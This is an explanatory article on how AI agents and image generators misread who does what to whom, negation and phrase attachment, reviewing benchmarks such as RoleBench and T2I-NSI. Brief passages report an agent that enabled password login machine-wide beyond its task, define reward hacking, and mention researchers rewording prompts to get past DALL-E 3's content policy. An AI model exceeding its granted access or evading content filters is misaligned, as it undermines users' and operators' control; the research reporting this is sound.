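# Misreading who does what to whom as a source of unintended agent behavior

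## What an instruction says beyond its words

A structural misreading is an error in which an AI system takes the words of an instruction correctly, along with the things they name, but relates them wrongly and then acts on the wrong reading. Take a request that someone in a small firm might type to an office assistant program:

> Send a reminder to every client with an overdue invoice, do not copy Sam, and ask Dana to forward the replies to Omar.

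Someone who saw only an alphabetical list of these words would know that the job involves reminders, clients, invoices and three colleagues, but not who forwards what to whom, whether Sam gets a copy, how many messages go out, or whether the invoice identifies the client or is sent with the reminder. A reader of the full instruction works out most of this from word order and a few small words like "not" and "to", and the rest from common sense.

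The assistant program is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions. Most agents are built around a *language model*, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues and has been further trained to follow instructions. By itself, it only produces text. To act on other software, it writes a *tool call*, a structured command consisting of a function name and its arguments, which ordinary code then executes. An *image generator* turns a written description into a picture. Like the assistant, it has to work out who does what to whom from the same sort of sentence, and anyone can see at a glance when it gets this wrong.

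Suppose the firm has three clients. Acme and Birch are late with a payment; Cole owes nothing. Once the agent has looked this up in the accounts, the correct calls (with addresses shortened to names) are:

```
send_email(to=["acme"],  cc=[], text="Your invoice is overdue.")
send_email(to=["birch"], cc=[], text="Your invoice is overdue.")
send_email(to=["dana"],  cc=[], text="Please forward the clients' replies to Omar.")
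```

### Four wrong readings

Start with the last call. An agent that swaps the two colleagues writes this instead, and leaves the reminders as they were:

```
send_email(to=["omar"], cc=[], text="Please forward the clients' replies to Dana.")
```

It has confused *roles*, the parts that parties play in an action. The *doer* performs the action that a verb names, and the *undergoer* is the party or thing the action is done to. In the forwarding, Dana is the doer, the replies are the undergoer and Omar is the recipient. Linguists call these parts "thematic roles" and call the doer the "agent", which has a different meaning in AI. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes these roles more plainly in its title.

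To write the correct call, a model has to keep Dana linked to forwarding and Omar to receiving. An internal link between a thing and its role, or an attribute such as colour, is called a *binding*. Denning and colleagues examined four language models and concluded that the models can extract roles, but that roles affect the models' internal representations of a sentence less than they affect people's.

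The next error concerns Sam:

```
send_email(to=["acme"],  cc=["sam"], text="Your invoice is overdue.")
send_email(to=["birch"], cc=["sam"], text="Your invoice is overdue.")
```

The agent has correctly connected Sam with copying but lost the "not". The *scope* of a word such as "not", "every", "only" or "except" is the stretch of an instruction that the word governs. In the request, the scope of "not" is "copy Sam", and it ends at the comma. Losing the word amounts to shrinking its scope to nothing. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and extend the "not" over "ask Dana", in which case Dana never hears about the replies.

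"Every" has a scope as well. Compare the two correct reminders with this single call:

```
send_email(to=["acme", "birch"], cc=[], text="Your invoice is overdue.")
```

The agent is meant to send each late client a separate reminder, but it reads the instruction as asking for one reminder sent to all of them. Both clients get reminded, but each can now see the other's address and learn that the other is behind on its payments.

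The remaining error turns on "with an overdue invoice":

```
send_email(to=["acme"],  cc=[], text="Payment reminder.", files=["acme_invoice.pdf"])
send_email(to=["birch"], cc=[], text="Payment reminder.", files=["acme_invoice.pdf"])
send_email(to=["cole"],  cc=[], text="Payment reminder.", files=["acme_invoice.pdf"])
```

In grammar, *attachment* refers to which word a phrase modifies. Here the phrase belongs with "client" and identifies who should get a message. The agent has attached it to "reminder" instead, so the phrase no longer excludes anyone. Cole, which owes nothing, receives a payment reminder along with another company's invoice. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) illustrate the same problem with "Bill saw the girl with binoculars", where a reader may at first think Bill looked through the binoculars and later find out that the girl was holding them.

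All of these wrong calls are well formed, so the email system accepts them without error, and an agent's report of "reminders sent" is true. One success is also weak evidence that the agent understood the instruction. If Dana usually does the forwarding in this firm, an agent that ignores word order will still get the request right. A tester can expose this problem with a *matched pair*, two instructions that use nearly the same words but differ in who does what to whom, so that the correct outcomes differ. An example is "Ask Dana to forward the replies to Omar" and "Ask Omar to forward the replies to Dana." An agent that always writes to Dana passes on the first and fails on the second.

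### Misreading, ambiguity and missing information

An agent misreads an instruction only when the instruction has one reasonable reading and the agent takes another. "Remind the clients and suppliers with overdue invoices" is ambiguous because it may mean all the clients or only those with overdue invoices, and a user could sensibly want either. An agent that picks the unwanted meaning and emails the wrong people has guessed wrong, but it has not misread the instruction.

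An *underspecified* request has a clear meaning but leaves out something the agent needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The listener understands the words but can't tell which city the speaker means to visit. In *LHAW*, a method for removing information from agents' tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that an ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each of which can lead to a complete answer, while an underspecified one cannot be solved until the agent obtains the missing information. One of their office examples is "Send the report to the team", which leaves open which team, and whether to use email or chat.

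Two of the four reminder errors come from readings that English grammar allows. "A reminder to every client" can mean one shared reminder, and "with an overdue invoice" can go with "reminder", so the request is ambiguous by grammar alone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an ambiguous sentence need not leave anyone in doubt about what the speaker meant. A reader who knows how offices work knows that a person chasing late payments does not want to reveal the late payers to each other, so only one reading of the request is reasonable.

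Reversed roles are the clearest test of structural misreading, because judging an error of scope or attachment will often depend on someone's view of what a sensible user would have wanted. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage*, a discussion of how complete a reader's understanding has to be, contrasts "The girl pushed the boy" with "Some girl pushed every boy". A reader who thinks the first sentence means that the boy did the pushing has plainly misunderstood it. If the speaker of the second sentence meant a different girl for each boy and the reader imagines one girl pushing them all, it is much harder to say whether the reader's understanding is good enough.

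Two related errors are easier to distinguish from misreading who does what to whom. If the firm employs two people named Dana and the agent writes to the wrong one, it has understood the relation but picked the wrong person, which is a *reference error*. An agent can also understand a request but carry it out wrongly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly infers that the user wants to keep a file and then clicks Delete instead of Save.

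Sorting errors this way matters because the obvious remedy for an unclear request is to ask about it. Asking can help a great deal. Pu and colleagues removed two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise solve. Its success rate, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts worked, fell to 38.7%, but it regained 41.9 percentage points when it could question a simulated user. But models often don't ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models frequently recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answer directly when simply asked the question.

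Unclear instructions are a particular problem when they concern limits on what an agent may do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its context and tools) on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with ambiguous or missing information. When the unclear part was a constraint, the share of runs that finished the work fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. The second drop overstates how badly the agents misread their instructions, because the scoring counted rules that some versions never disclosed. Even so, Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would mostly have helped them finish the work and would have left most of the violations in place.

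An agent has even less reason to ask when it misreads the structure of an instruction. If it has decided that Omar is the person who forwards, the task it sees is coherent and has no missing details.

### Human readers and the unlikely event

People also make this mistake. In 2003 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira played listeners sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and asked them to name the doer or the undergoer. Cutter, Paterson and Filik summarise her three experiments in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*. Listeners were right about 96% of the time when the doer came first in the sentence, whether or not the event was plausible. When the undergoer came first, they were right about 86% of the time for plausible events and about 72% for implausible ones. As expected, listeners who got the example wrong took the dog to be the biter.

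Ferreira explained this with two rules of thumb: people take the first noun to be the doer, and they favor the most likely event. They also analyze the grammar properly, and that analysis usually, but not always, determines their interpretation. She and her colleagues call this "good-enough" processing. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with an essentially matched pair of sentences. People answered questions about who did the catching with 90% accuracy after "The fish was caught by the angler" and 74% after "The angler was caught by the fish", still far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Plausibility made no significant difference for questions about who got caught.

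Researchers disagree about whether these people misread the sentences. Cutter and colleagues had 120 people read "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", or an equivalent sentence that put the doer first, and then timed their reading of a second sentence in which either the king or the peasant rode home. Readers who had swapped the roles should have slowed down when the peasant rode home. The timings showed no sign of this, which suggests that readers understand the sentence at first and confuse the roles later, when a question makes them recall who did what. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, reviewed 21 studies that tested the theory directly and found the evidence mixed.

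There's also a more charitable view, on which the "error" is a sensible repair. On this account a listener weighs how likely a speaker is to have meant some sentence against how likely that sentence is to have got garbled on the way:

P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → heard)

The first factor on the right is the prior probability of the intended sentence, and the second is the probability that a slip or noise turned it into the one that arrived. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, tested this account on implausible German sentences, such as one about a bone eating a dachshund. When asked yes-or-no questions, readers rarely reinterpreted implausible passives, but they often reinterpreted implausible sentences that put the object before the subject. In those sentences, swapping the two German forms of "the" gives a more likely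 meaning and a more common sentence pattern. Readers reinterpreted them more often when implausible sentences were rare in the experiment.

Language models can show the same tendency. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and models sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man hunted the deer. People got 37% of such questions right. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 78%, though newer systems have long since overtaken it. Both people and models did better when the noun was an unlikely thing to hunt, such as a child. The human score should be read with some caution, because readers saw one word at a time and "yes" counted as wrong even though the sentence doesn't strictly rule it out. Given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the image generator DALL-E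 3 drew the boy washing the dog, a mistake that is harder to excuse.

People also weigh plausibility against grammar, at least by the time they have to answer. In conversation, it is often wise to assume the speaker meant the likelier event, because slips of the tongue are more common than events as unlikely as a man biting a dog. But the same habit can make an agent do the reverse of what a user asked. If Omar usually forwards things to Dana, a user who wants Dana to forward something to Omar this once has to rely on word order to say so, and an agent that "repairs" the request will undo the one thing the user took care to specify.

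### Is it a failure of its own?

Jones and colleagues, who study agents that operate computers, reserve the term "unintended behavior" for unsafe conduct that departs from what the user meant, arises from harmless instructions, and shows coordinated effort towards the wrong outcome. In their leading example, an agent asked to set up one account with limited privileges enabled password login for the whole machine. They distinguish these cases from ordinary mistakes, like the click on Delete, which they expect more capable agents to stop making. A structural misreading doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agent that copies Sam pursues the wrong outcome steadily and competently, but the cause may be just a missed "not", and the harm may be trivial.

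AI safety researchers have names for two ways in which a capable system can competently do the wrong thing. *Goal misgeneralization* is competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the measure used for training or grading without doing what the measure was meant to track. The agent that wrote to Omar may have had no goal beyond carrying out the request, and no score to gain by getting it backwards. Does either name cover its error, or is it a separate kind of failure?

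## Reversed roles: confusing the doer with the undergoer

When a user wants Dana to forward something and the agent emails Omar instead, the agent may never have worked out the roles from the sentence. A model learns from its training data what usually happens between two parties. In a *prior-driven reading*, it assumes that usual relation regardless of the instruction, so it emails Omar if he is the one who normally does the forwarding.

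This explanation predicts errors in one direction, towards the usual event. Suppose a tester asks for pictures using matched pairs like "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat". An image generator that always draws the usual event gets every usual request right and every unusual one wrong. A generator that picks the chaser at random gets half of each right. Both score 50% overall, so the tester has to compare the two directions:

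asymmetry = P(reversed | unusual request) − P(reversed | usual request)

The result is 1 for the generator that always draws the usual event and 0 for the one that picks at random. It is also 0 for a generator that reverses a tenth of all requests, however likely the event. A drop in accuracy on unusual requests is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a system can fail at an unusual request without reversing the roles.

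### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran an early systematic test on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They combined 15 relations with 12 characters and objects, largely at random, to get 75 short prompts. DALL-E 2 generated 18 pictures for each, and 169 people picked out the ones that matched the prompt. On average, they picked only 22.2% of the pictures. The rate was somewhat higher for actions such as pushing and helping (28.4%) than for spatial relations such as "in" and "under" (16.9%).

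"Touching" had the highest average acceptance rate of any relation, at 42%, but people accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspected that DALL-E 2 was drawing children and bowls as they usually appear together in its training images. They also found that it easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, which fits this explanation. However, the 75 prompts weren't matched pairs, and a judge could reject a picture for many reasons besides reversed roles, so the 22% figure shows a general weakness in a model that is now more than four years old.

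DALL-E 3 did much better. Fu, Lee and colleagues gave it the same 75 prompts in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), after rewording 25 of them to get past the service's content policy. Agreement rose for every relation they could compare, and for "on", "near" and "in" it rose from under 40% to over 80%.

They then swapped the two parties, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". This test used 30 pairs drawn from relations that DALL-E 3 had handled well. Agreement was significantly lower for the swapped prompts (p = 0.001), with the largest drops for "on", "in" and "chasing". "Near" and "touching" barely changed, as one would expect, since swapping the parties leaves the meaning the same. "Helping" also barely changed, even though swapping the parties does change its meaning. Conwell and Ullman had noticed that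 judges can be generous with "helping", because a picture of one robot touching another could pass for help, and the same generosity would hide a reversal.

DALL-E 3 failed more often on the unusual direction, but not all of those failures were necessarily reversals. Fu and colleagues inspected the pictures for swapped prompts that fewer than a fifth of the judges had accepted. Nearly all of these either lacked the requested relation or had the roles reversed, and the reported figure combines the two. If the prompt asks for a rabbit chasing a tiger, a picture of a tiger chasing a rabbit supports the prior-driven explanation, but a picture of the two sitting side by side does not.

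Fu and colleagues also found that DALL-E 3 did worse on prompts that a language model rated as less probable, but the correlation was only 0.09. That is statistically significant across 600 pictures, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how people ranked them.

### Both directions of the same action

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built RoleBench, a test that comes much closer to measuring the asymmetry. It covers ten actions: chasing, riding, throwing, holding, following, feeding, pulling, lifting, carrying and kissing. Each has a usual direction and a rare one, such as "astronaut riding horse" and "horse riding astronaut", or "woman feeding baby" and "baby feeding woman". A few of the "usual" directions are debatable, for example a fireman carrying a scientist.

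Each image generator drew 40 pictures per action and direction, or 800 in all. Half came from a plain prompt like "A photo of one mouse chasing one cat" and half from longer prompts that also described positions and expressions. A separate model then scored how well each picture fitted two captions, the one requested and its reverse. The measure of bias is

β = score for the reversed caption − score for the requested caption

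so a positive β means that the picture fits the opposite of the request better than the request itself. The table shows the average scores from Malakouti and Kovashka's main comparison, out of 100.

| Generator | Usual direction requested: fits usual caption | Usual direction requested: fits rare caption | Rare direction requested: fits usual caption | Rare direction requested: fits rare caption |
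|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 84.0 | 57.7 | 79.7 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 53.3 | 73.6 | 56.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.9 | 51.3 | 80.4 | 59.5 |
| AuraFlow 2 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| DALL-E 3 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 84.9 | 68.9 |

Pictures from SDXL, an open image generator from 2023, got nearly the same scores whichever direction the prompt specified, for example "mouse chasing cat" or "cat chasing mouse". With DALL-E 3, asking for the rare direction raised the fit with the rare caption from 60.6 to 68.9, but the usual caption still fitted better by 16 points. For all five generators, β was negative for the usual direction and positive for the rare one, a pattern that general weakness at drawing actions wouldn't produce.

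The size of the gap is less certain, because a model did the scoring. If the scorer shares the generators' biases, it may give "cat chasing mouse" a high score whatever the picture shows. When people rated some of DALL-E 3's pictures, their ratings correlated with β at only 0.49. Fu and colleagues found a similar problem when five other models judged pictures. The models' scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.43 to 0.56, while the ratings of two groups of people correlated at 0.91.

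Malakouti and Kovashka argue that the errors can't be explained just by generators having seen too few mice chasing anything, because the generators can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is rare too. They think "mouse chasing cat" is different because its opposite is so common. DALL-E 3 had the right direction on average both for substitute prompts like "mouse chasing cheese" (β of −11.8) and for their reverses, like "cheese chasing mouse" (−9.9). This is a good argument, but not an independent test, because Malakouti and Kovashka had looked for substitutes that showed little bias.

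A cleaner design would first establish what a generator draws when the prompt leaves the matter open, then test whether its errors match that default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) does this for stereotyped attributes, though not for roles. It gives the generator Qwen-Image neutral prompts, then prompts that explicitly ask for the stereotype or its opposite. When all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, 31.0% of the pictures meant to show the opposite still showed the stereotype. When none of the neutral pictures showed it, the rate was 2.8%. Strong defaults can override an explicit prompt, at least in this generator.

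### Teaching the rare direction through other pairs

If the common opposite is the problem, a generator might learn the rare direction from examples that avoid it. Malakouti and Kovashka tested this idea with a method called ReBind. For "mouse chasing cat", it works as follows:

1. A language model replaces one party at a time. "Mouse chasing boy" keeps the mouse as the doer, and "boy chasing cat" keeps the cat as the undergoer.
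2. DALL-E 3 draws pictures of these substitute events from detailed prompts. ReBind keeps only pictures with a negative β, where the action goes the right way.
3. SDXL trains briefly on the accepted pictures with plain prompts, adjusting a small set of added weights. The examples with the mouse as doer gradually count for more, because generators find the unusual doer harder to learn.
4. SDXL then has to draw a mouse chasing a cat, a combination that was not among the training examples.

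This reduced SDXL's average β over the ten rare prompts from 23.1 to 7.9. Human judges who compared the best pictures from each model preferred the retrained version in 69% of comparisons and the original in 22%. Training directly on DALL-E 3's pictures of both directions worked less well, leaving β at 14.7. DALL-E 3 often draws the usual event for both prompts, so its pictures of the rare direction were poor training data.

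Most of the improvement came from a weaker fit with the reversed caption, which fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The fit with the requested caption rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. By this measure, SDXL mostly learned to avoid drawing the usual event and got only slightly better at drawing the unusual one. Results for usual requests also got a little worse. Their β went from −26.3 to −16.9, so the pictures still had the right direction but by a smaller margin.

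SDXL also did not learn a general rule about doers and undergoers. In a further experiment, Malakouti and Kovashka trained one model on six of the actions. On rare prompts from those six, β fell from 19.5 to 1.4. On two prompts about feeding and kissing, which were not among the six, it fell only from 38.3 to 36.4. Had the model learned how English marks the doer, its improvement should have carried over to actions outside its training.

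Both versions of SDXL also failed on events with three parties. Neither could clearly draw "a puppy throwing a ball to a boy", which has a doer, an undergoer and a recipient, like the request to forward replies to Omar. Describing in the prompt where each party stands and how it looks helped DALL-E 3 slightly on rare directions but made SDXL worse.

### Newer image generators

These generators are old by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, had people grade five open generators, including the stronger Flux, on 27 kinds of difficult prompt. Success rates on the kind they call "Opposite of Normal Relation" ranged from 0% to 6.7%. These rates are very low, but the label could cover more than swapped doers and undergoers, and the study tested only open models from 2023 and 2024.

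*Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana, both from 2025. One of its tests starts with a picture of, for example, a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The generator has to edit it so that the dog is sleeping and the cat is jumping. Each instruction comes in two versions with the same meaning, one naming the animals in their left-to-right order in the picture and the other in the reverse order.

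Reversing the order lowered accuracy for all eight generators in this test. GPT-Image dropped from 94.4% to 79.6%, Midjourney v7 from 87.3% to 82.1%, and Nano Banana from 96.3% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues excluded unclear pictures from scoring and counted an edit as wrong only when it swapped the parties' actions. So GPT-Image gave the actions to the wrong parties in about one in five usable edits when the order didn't match the picture.

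These errors can occur even when neither version of an event is more usual, as with a cat or a dog jumping. The generators seem instead to position things by order of mention, and Zhang and colleagues found that captions on the web tend to mention the thing on the left first. Image generators appear to have rough counterparts of both rules of thumb that misled Ferreira's listeners, one based on word order and the other on likelihood, so a swapped pair of animals does not by itself show that the generator defaulted to the likelier event. The editing score also mixes separate actions, such as sleeping and jumping, with actions that one party does to the other.

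Broader comparisons of newer generators can miss role reversal. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, tested four commercial generators on 48 complicated descriptions of real photographs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image came first with 84.8 points out of 100, followed by FLUX.2 with 82.3. Their list of eleven error types includes miscounted objects, misplaced objects and colours on the wrong object, but not a doer and undergoer who have traded places. The high scores show that these generators can follow long, detailed prompts. They don't show whether the generators would draw a horse riding an astronaut, since descriptions of real photographs are unlikely to include such a scene.

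### Reversed roles in text

Researchers noticed similar errors in language models before image generators were good enough to test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test, in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but models of the time, including Google's BERT, mostly accepted such inferences. McCoy and colleagues attributed this to a shortcut learned from the training examples, where a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually did follow from it.

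Doctors are no more likely to pay actors than actors are to pay doctors, so that reading isn't driven by priors. A model using this shortcut ignores roles, so it would also accept the correct statement that the actor paid the doctor, and it wouldn't favor either direction.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, used events that do have a usual direction. They took 120 pairs of sentences such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". For each, they calculated the verb's *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable a model finds a word given the words before it:

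surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | preceding words)

A model that tracks roles should give "served" a higher surprisal when the customer does the serving. Lee and colleagues tested seven small models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families. The models responded less to swapped roles than to a change of noun, such as an author hiring "readers" instead of an "illustrator", and the smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to swapped roles.

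Lee and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 still distinguished the two roles in its attention, the weights a model uses to draw information from earlier words. In the part of the model that best picked out the verb's doer, the doer received about 53% of the attention and the other noun less than 20%, whichever noun was the doer. They suggest that the models can identify who is in which role but use this information poorly when judging the verb.

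The weak response to swapped roles could reflect a bias towards the usual event, since a model that registers only a waitress and a customer would predict serving in either sentence. But weak sensitivity to roles would give the same result. The experiment never required a model to identify who served whom, so it can't show how often models reversed the roles. People's brain responses are also much the same for the two sentences at first, even though people go on to understand the difference.

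The garden-path sentences from Amouyal and colleagues give clearer evidence that misreadings tend toward likely events. The researchers also tested rearranged versions without the grammatical ambiguity, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People still often said that the man hunted the deer, and plausibility affected their answers more than word order did. Language models generally showed the same pattern, most clearly the larger and stronger ones.

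The man is the hunter in both the correct reading and the wrong one, so this error isn't a role reversal. The mistake is to think he hunted the deer. Some of the wrong answers were probably guesses about the situation, perhaps reasonable ones, from models that had understood the sentence. When the models had to split each sentence into two statements instead of answering a question, almost all of them got more than 90% of the rearranged sentences right, whether or not the event was plausible.

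In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (October 2026), Wilson and Frank tested people and models with an invented verb, "blork", so that they could not rely on familiar events. People and models learned from active sentences which nouns could blork and which could be blorked. They then had to place the same nouns in passive sentences such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___". Anyone who knows how the English passive works can do this without knowing what "blork" means.

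In the first experiment, the doers were white things and the undergoers were red things, a combination that fits no ordinary English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which makes "blork" resemble "house" or "shelter". All the models did worse on passive than on active sentences in both experiments, while the human participants, 40 per experiment, showed no reliable difference. In the third experiment, which tested only models, people blorked drinks. BERT did about as well on passives as on actives, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives. GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Pythia still did worse on passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that the successful models treated "blork" like "drink" or "sip" and applied what they had learned about those verbs.

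The first experiment suggests that prior expectations don't explain every reversed role, since there is no usual event between white things and red things. The models had trouble with the passive itself. In the third experiment, familiarity helped some of them get the roles right. Wilson and Frank didn't include the opposite case, with drinks blorking people, so their results can't show whether familiarity would also have caused the models to reverse roles. Their largest model has 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current agents, and learning a new verb is a different task from understanding "paid".

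A tester needs both pairs with a usual direction and pairs without one to tell the two causes apart. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is a neutral pair because neither person is more likely to be the cook. *ROLECUE* (2026) applies the same idea to models that interpret pictures, using 192 images in which a person in a red shirt does something to a person in a blue shirt, or the other way round. A system that handles the neutral pairs but turns "mouse chasing cat" into "cat chasing mouse" is following its prior about what usually happens. One that also mixes up Alice and Bob has trouble with roles in general, and correcting that prior would not be enough to fix it.

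## Negation: doing what the instruction excludes

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a desk without a lamp" and gets a desk with a lamp on it. The picture alone doesn't reveal how the generator went wrong. To find out, a tester also has to request the other half of a matched pair, "a desk with a lamp", and compare the results:

| "A desk with a lamp" | "A desk without a lamp" | The negation is |
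|---|---|---|
| Lamp | No lamp | obeyed |
| Lamp | Lamp | ignored |
| No lamp | Lamp | inverted |
| No lamp | No lamp | untested, because the generator never draws the lamp |

A generator that ignores the negation treats the prompt as a list of things to include. One that inverts the negation must be responding to the word, since the word changes the picture, but the change is the opposite of what was asked. The two faults need different repairs, because an inverting generator already responds differently to the two prompts and has to swap its responses, while an ignoring one has to start responding to the word at all. Testers can't rely on negated prompts alone, because a generator that never draws lamps gets every lampless desk right, as the last row shows.

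### Unwanted objects in pictures

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues built the T2I-NSI benchmark around such pairs in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026). Language models wrote the prompts, including 759,869 pairs based on a catalogue of 5,082 objects. Some pairs express negation with a separate word, as in "There is not an ambulance on the road". Others use a prefix ("unlit") or an opposite ("dirty" for "clean").

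Three generators with downloadable weights, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, each drew about 152,000 of the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image and Midjourney v7 drew between 228 and 1,200 pairs from a separate set. Three image-recognition models then scored how clearly the negated thing appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the benchmark took the median. These models are also bad at negation, so Gautam and colleagues asked them only about positive descriptions, such as "lit lamp". The sensitivity index for a pair is

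NSI = presence under the positive prompt − presence under the negated prompt

It is 1 for perfect obedience, 0 if the negation makes no difference and −1 for perfect inversion.

Suppose the three models give the lamp scores of 0.61, 0.95 and 0.85 when the prompt asks for a desk with a lamp, and 0.60, 0.88 and 0.80 when it asks for a desk without one. The medians are 0.85 and 0.80, so the index is 0.05, and both pictures clearly contain a lamp. If the second picture had no lamp and its scores were 0.59, 0.10 and 0.15, the index would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. But a generator that hardly ever draws lamps might have medians of 0.20 and 0.15, and its index would also be 0.05.

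Gautam and colleagues therefore warn that a low index does not by itself show that a generator misunderstood the negation. They also classify each pair by its two scores, counting 0.7 or more as present and 0.3 or less as absent. "Partly suppressed" in the table means the thing was present under the positive prompt and scored between 0.3 and 0.7 under the negated one.

| Generator | Index | Obeyed | Ignored | Partly suppressed | Inverted |
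|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 0.29% | 15.50% | 12.09% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.06% | 13.03% | 12.54% | 0.00% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.92% | 9.16% | 0.00% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.58% | 11.42% | 24.83% | 0.00% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 1.95% | 7.67% | 18.97% | 0.00% |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 0.00% | 19.30% | 13.16% | 0.00% |

Nearly all the remaining pairs, 62% to 74% depending on the generator, have no label because the thing scored below 0.7 even when the generator was prompted to include it. All three open generators drew the ambulance under both prompts. When the prompt described a tiger in a jungle clearing and then negated its presence, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 left the tiger out, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 still drew it.

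Easier prompts don't explain the lead of GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image. Gautam and colleagues gave the open generators the same 1,200 pairs as GPT-Image-1.5, and the open generators averaged 0.027 while GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 0.093. Midjourney, which generated images only for pairs with separate negative words, did no better than the open generators on those prompts.

The open generators inverted the negation in 5 of about 456,000 cases. The number is low partly because of the scoring. A pair can count as an inversion only if it scores 0.3 or less under the positive prompt, and only about 0.6% of pairs did. Nine human annotators also found few inversions. They judged 600 pairs of pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and their ratings amounted to an inversion in only three.

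The same annotators saw the negated thing in both pictures in 59.8% of pairs, several times the automatic rate for those two generators. They also saw more successes, 6.2% compared with 0.5%. The table therefore doesn't reliably show how often a user would get an unwanted lamp, but the annotations support its main pattern, that generators ignore negation far more often than they invert it.

Opposites were the easiest form of negation for every open generator, and separate words like "no" were the hardest. FLUX.2, for example, had an index of 0.058 for opposites and 0.027 for separate words. This makes sense if generators mostly draw whatever a prompt mentions, because "dirty" describes something to draw, while "no streetlights" mentions only the thing to leave out.

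### Cups that must not be red

A prompt can also exclude a property while keeping the object. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,800 prompts about colours, materials and relations, such as "a non-red cup" and "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Every object still has to appear, so a generator can't pass by leaving out the cup. Each prompt contains up to two positive and up to two negated statements, which separates the effect of negation from the effect of prompt complexity.

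Eleven generator set-ups produced four pictures for each prompt, and software that detects objects, colours and positions checked them. On 600 pictures, this software agreed with the majority of three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

Nine of the eleven image generators did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 72.8% to 29.0%, while Janus-Pro-7B fell only from 55.2% to 54.8%. With two positive and two negated statements, no generator got more than 8.4% of its pictures right. Adding positive statements also lowered scores, though, with the best score falling from 76.3% for one to 50.1% for two. Over the whole benchmark, 41.5% of failed statements were negated ones where the picture showed what the prompt had excluded.

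The score for colour fell most, from 85.0% to 31.3%. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a generator that ignored the phrase "non-red" would probably draw a cup of some other colour most of the time, and pass. A score of 31.3% suggests that mentioning red leads the generator to draw red. To confirm this, a tester would need a third prompt that doesn't mention colour, and Elfatairy and colleagues leave that control to future work.

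Negation seemed to affect relations less. Accuracy for "near" and "far from" fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%, and for "in front of" and "behind" it rose from 41.7% to 44.0%. But a generator that often fails to put a backpack in front of a parking meter will often satisfy "not in front of" by accident. In more than half of the passes for negated depth, the software couldn't determine which object was in front and passed the image by default.

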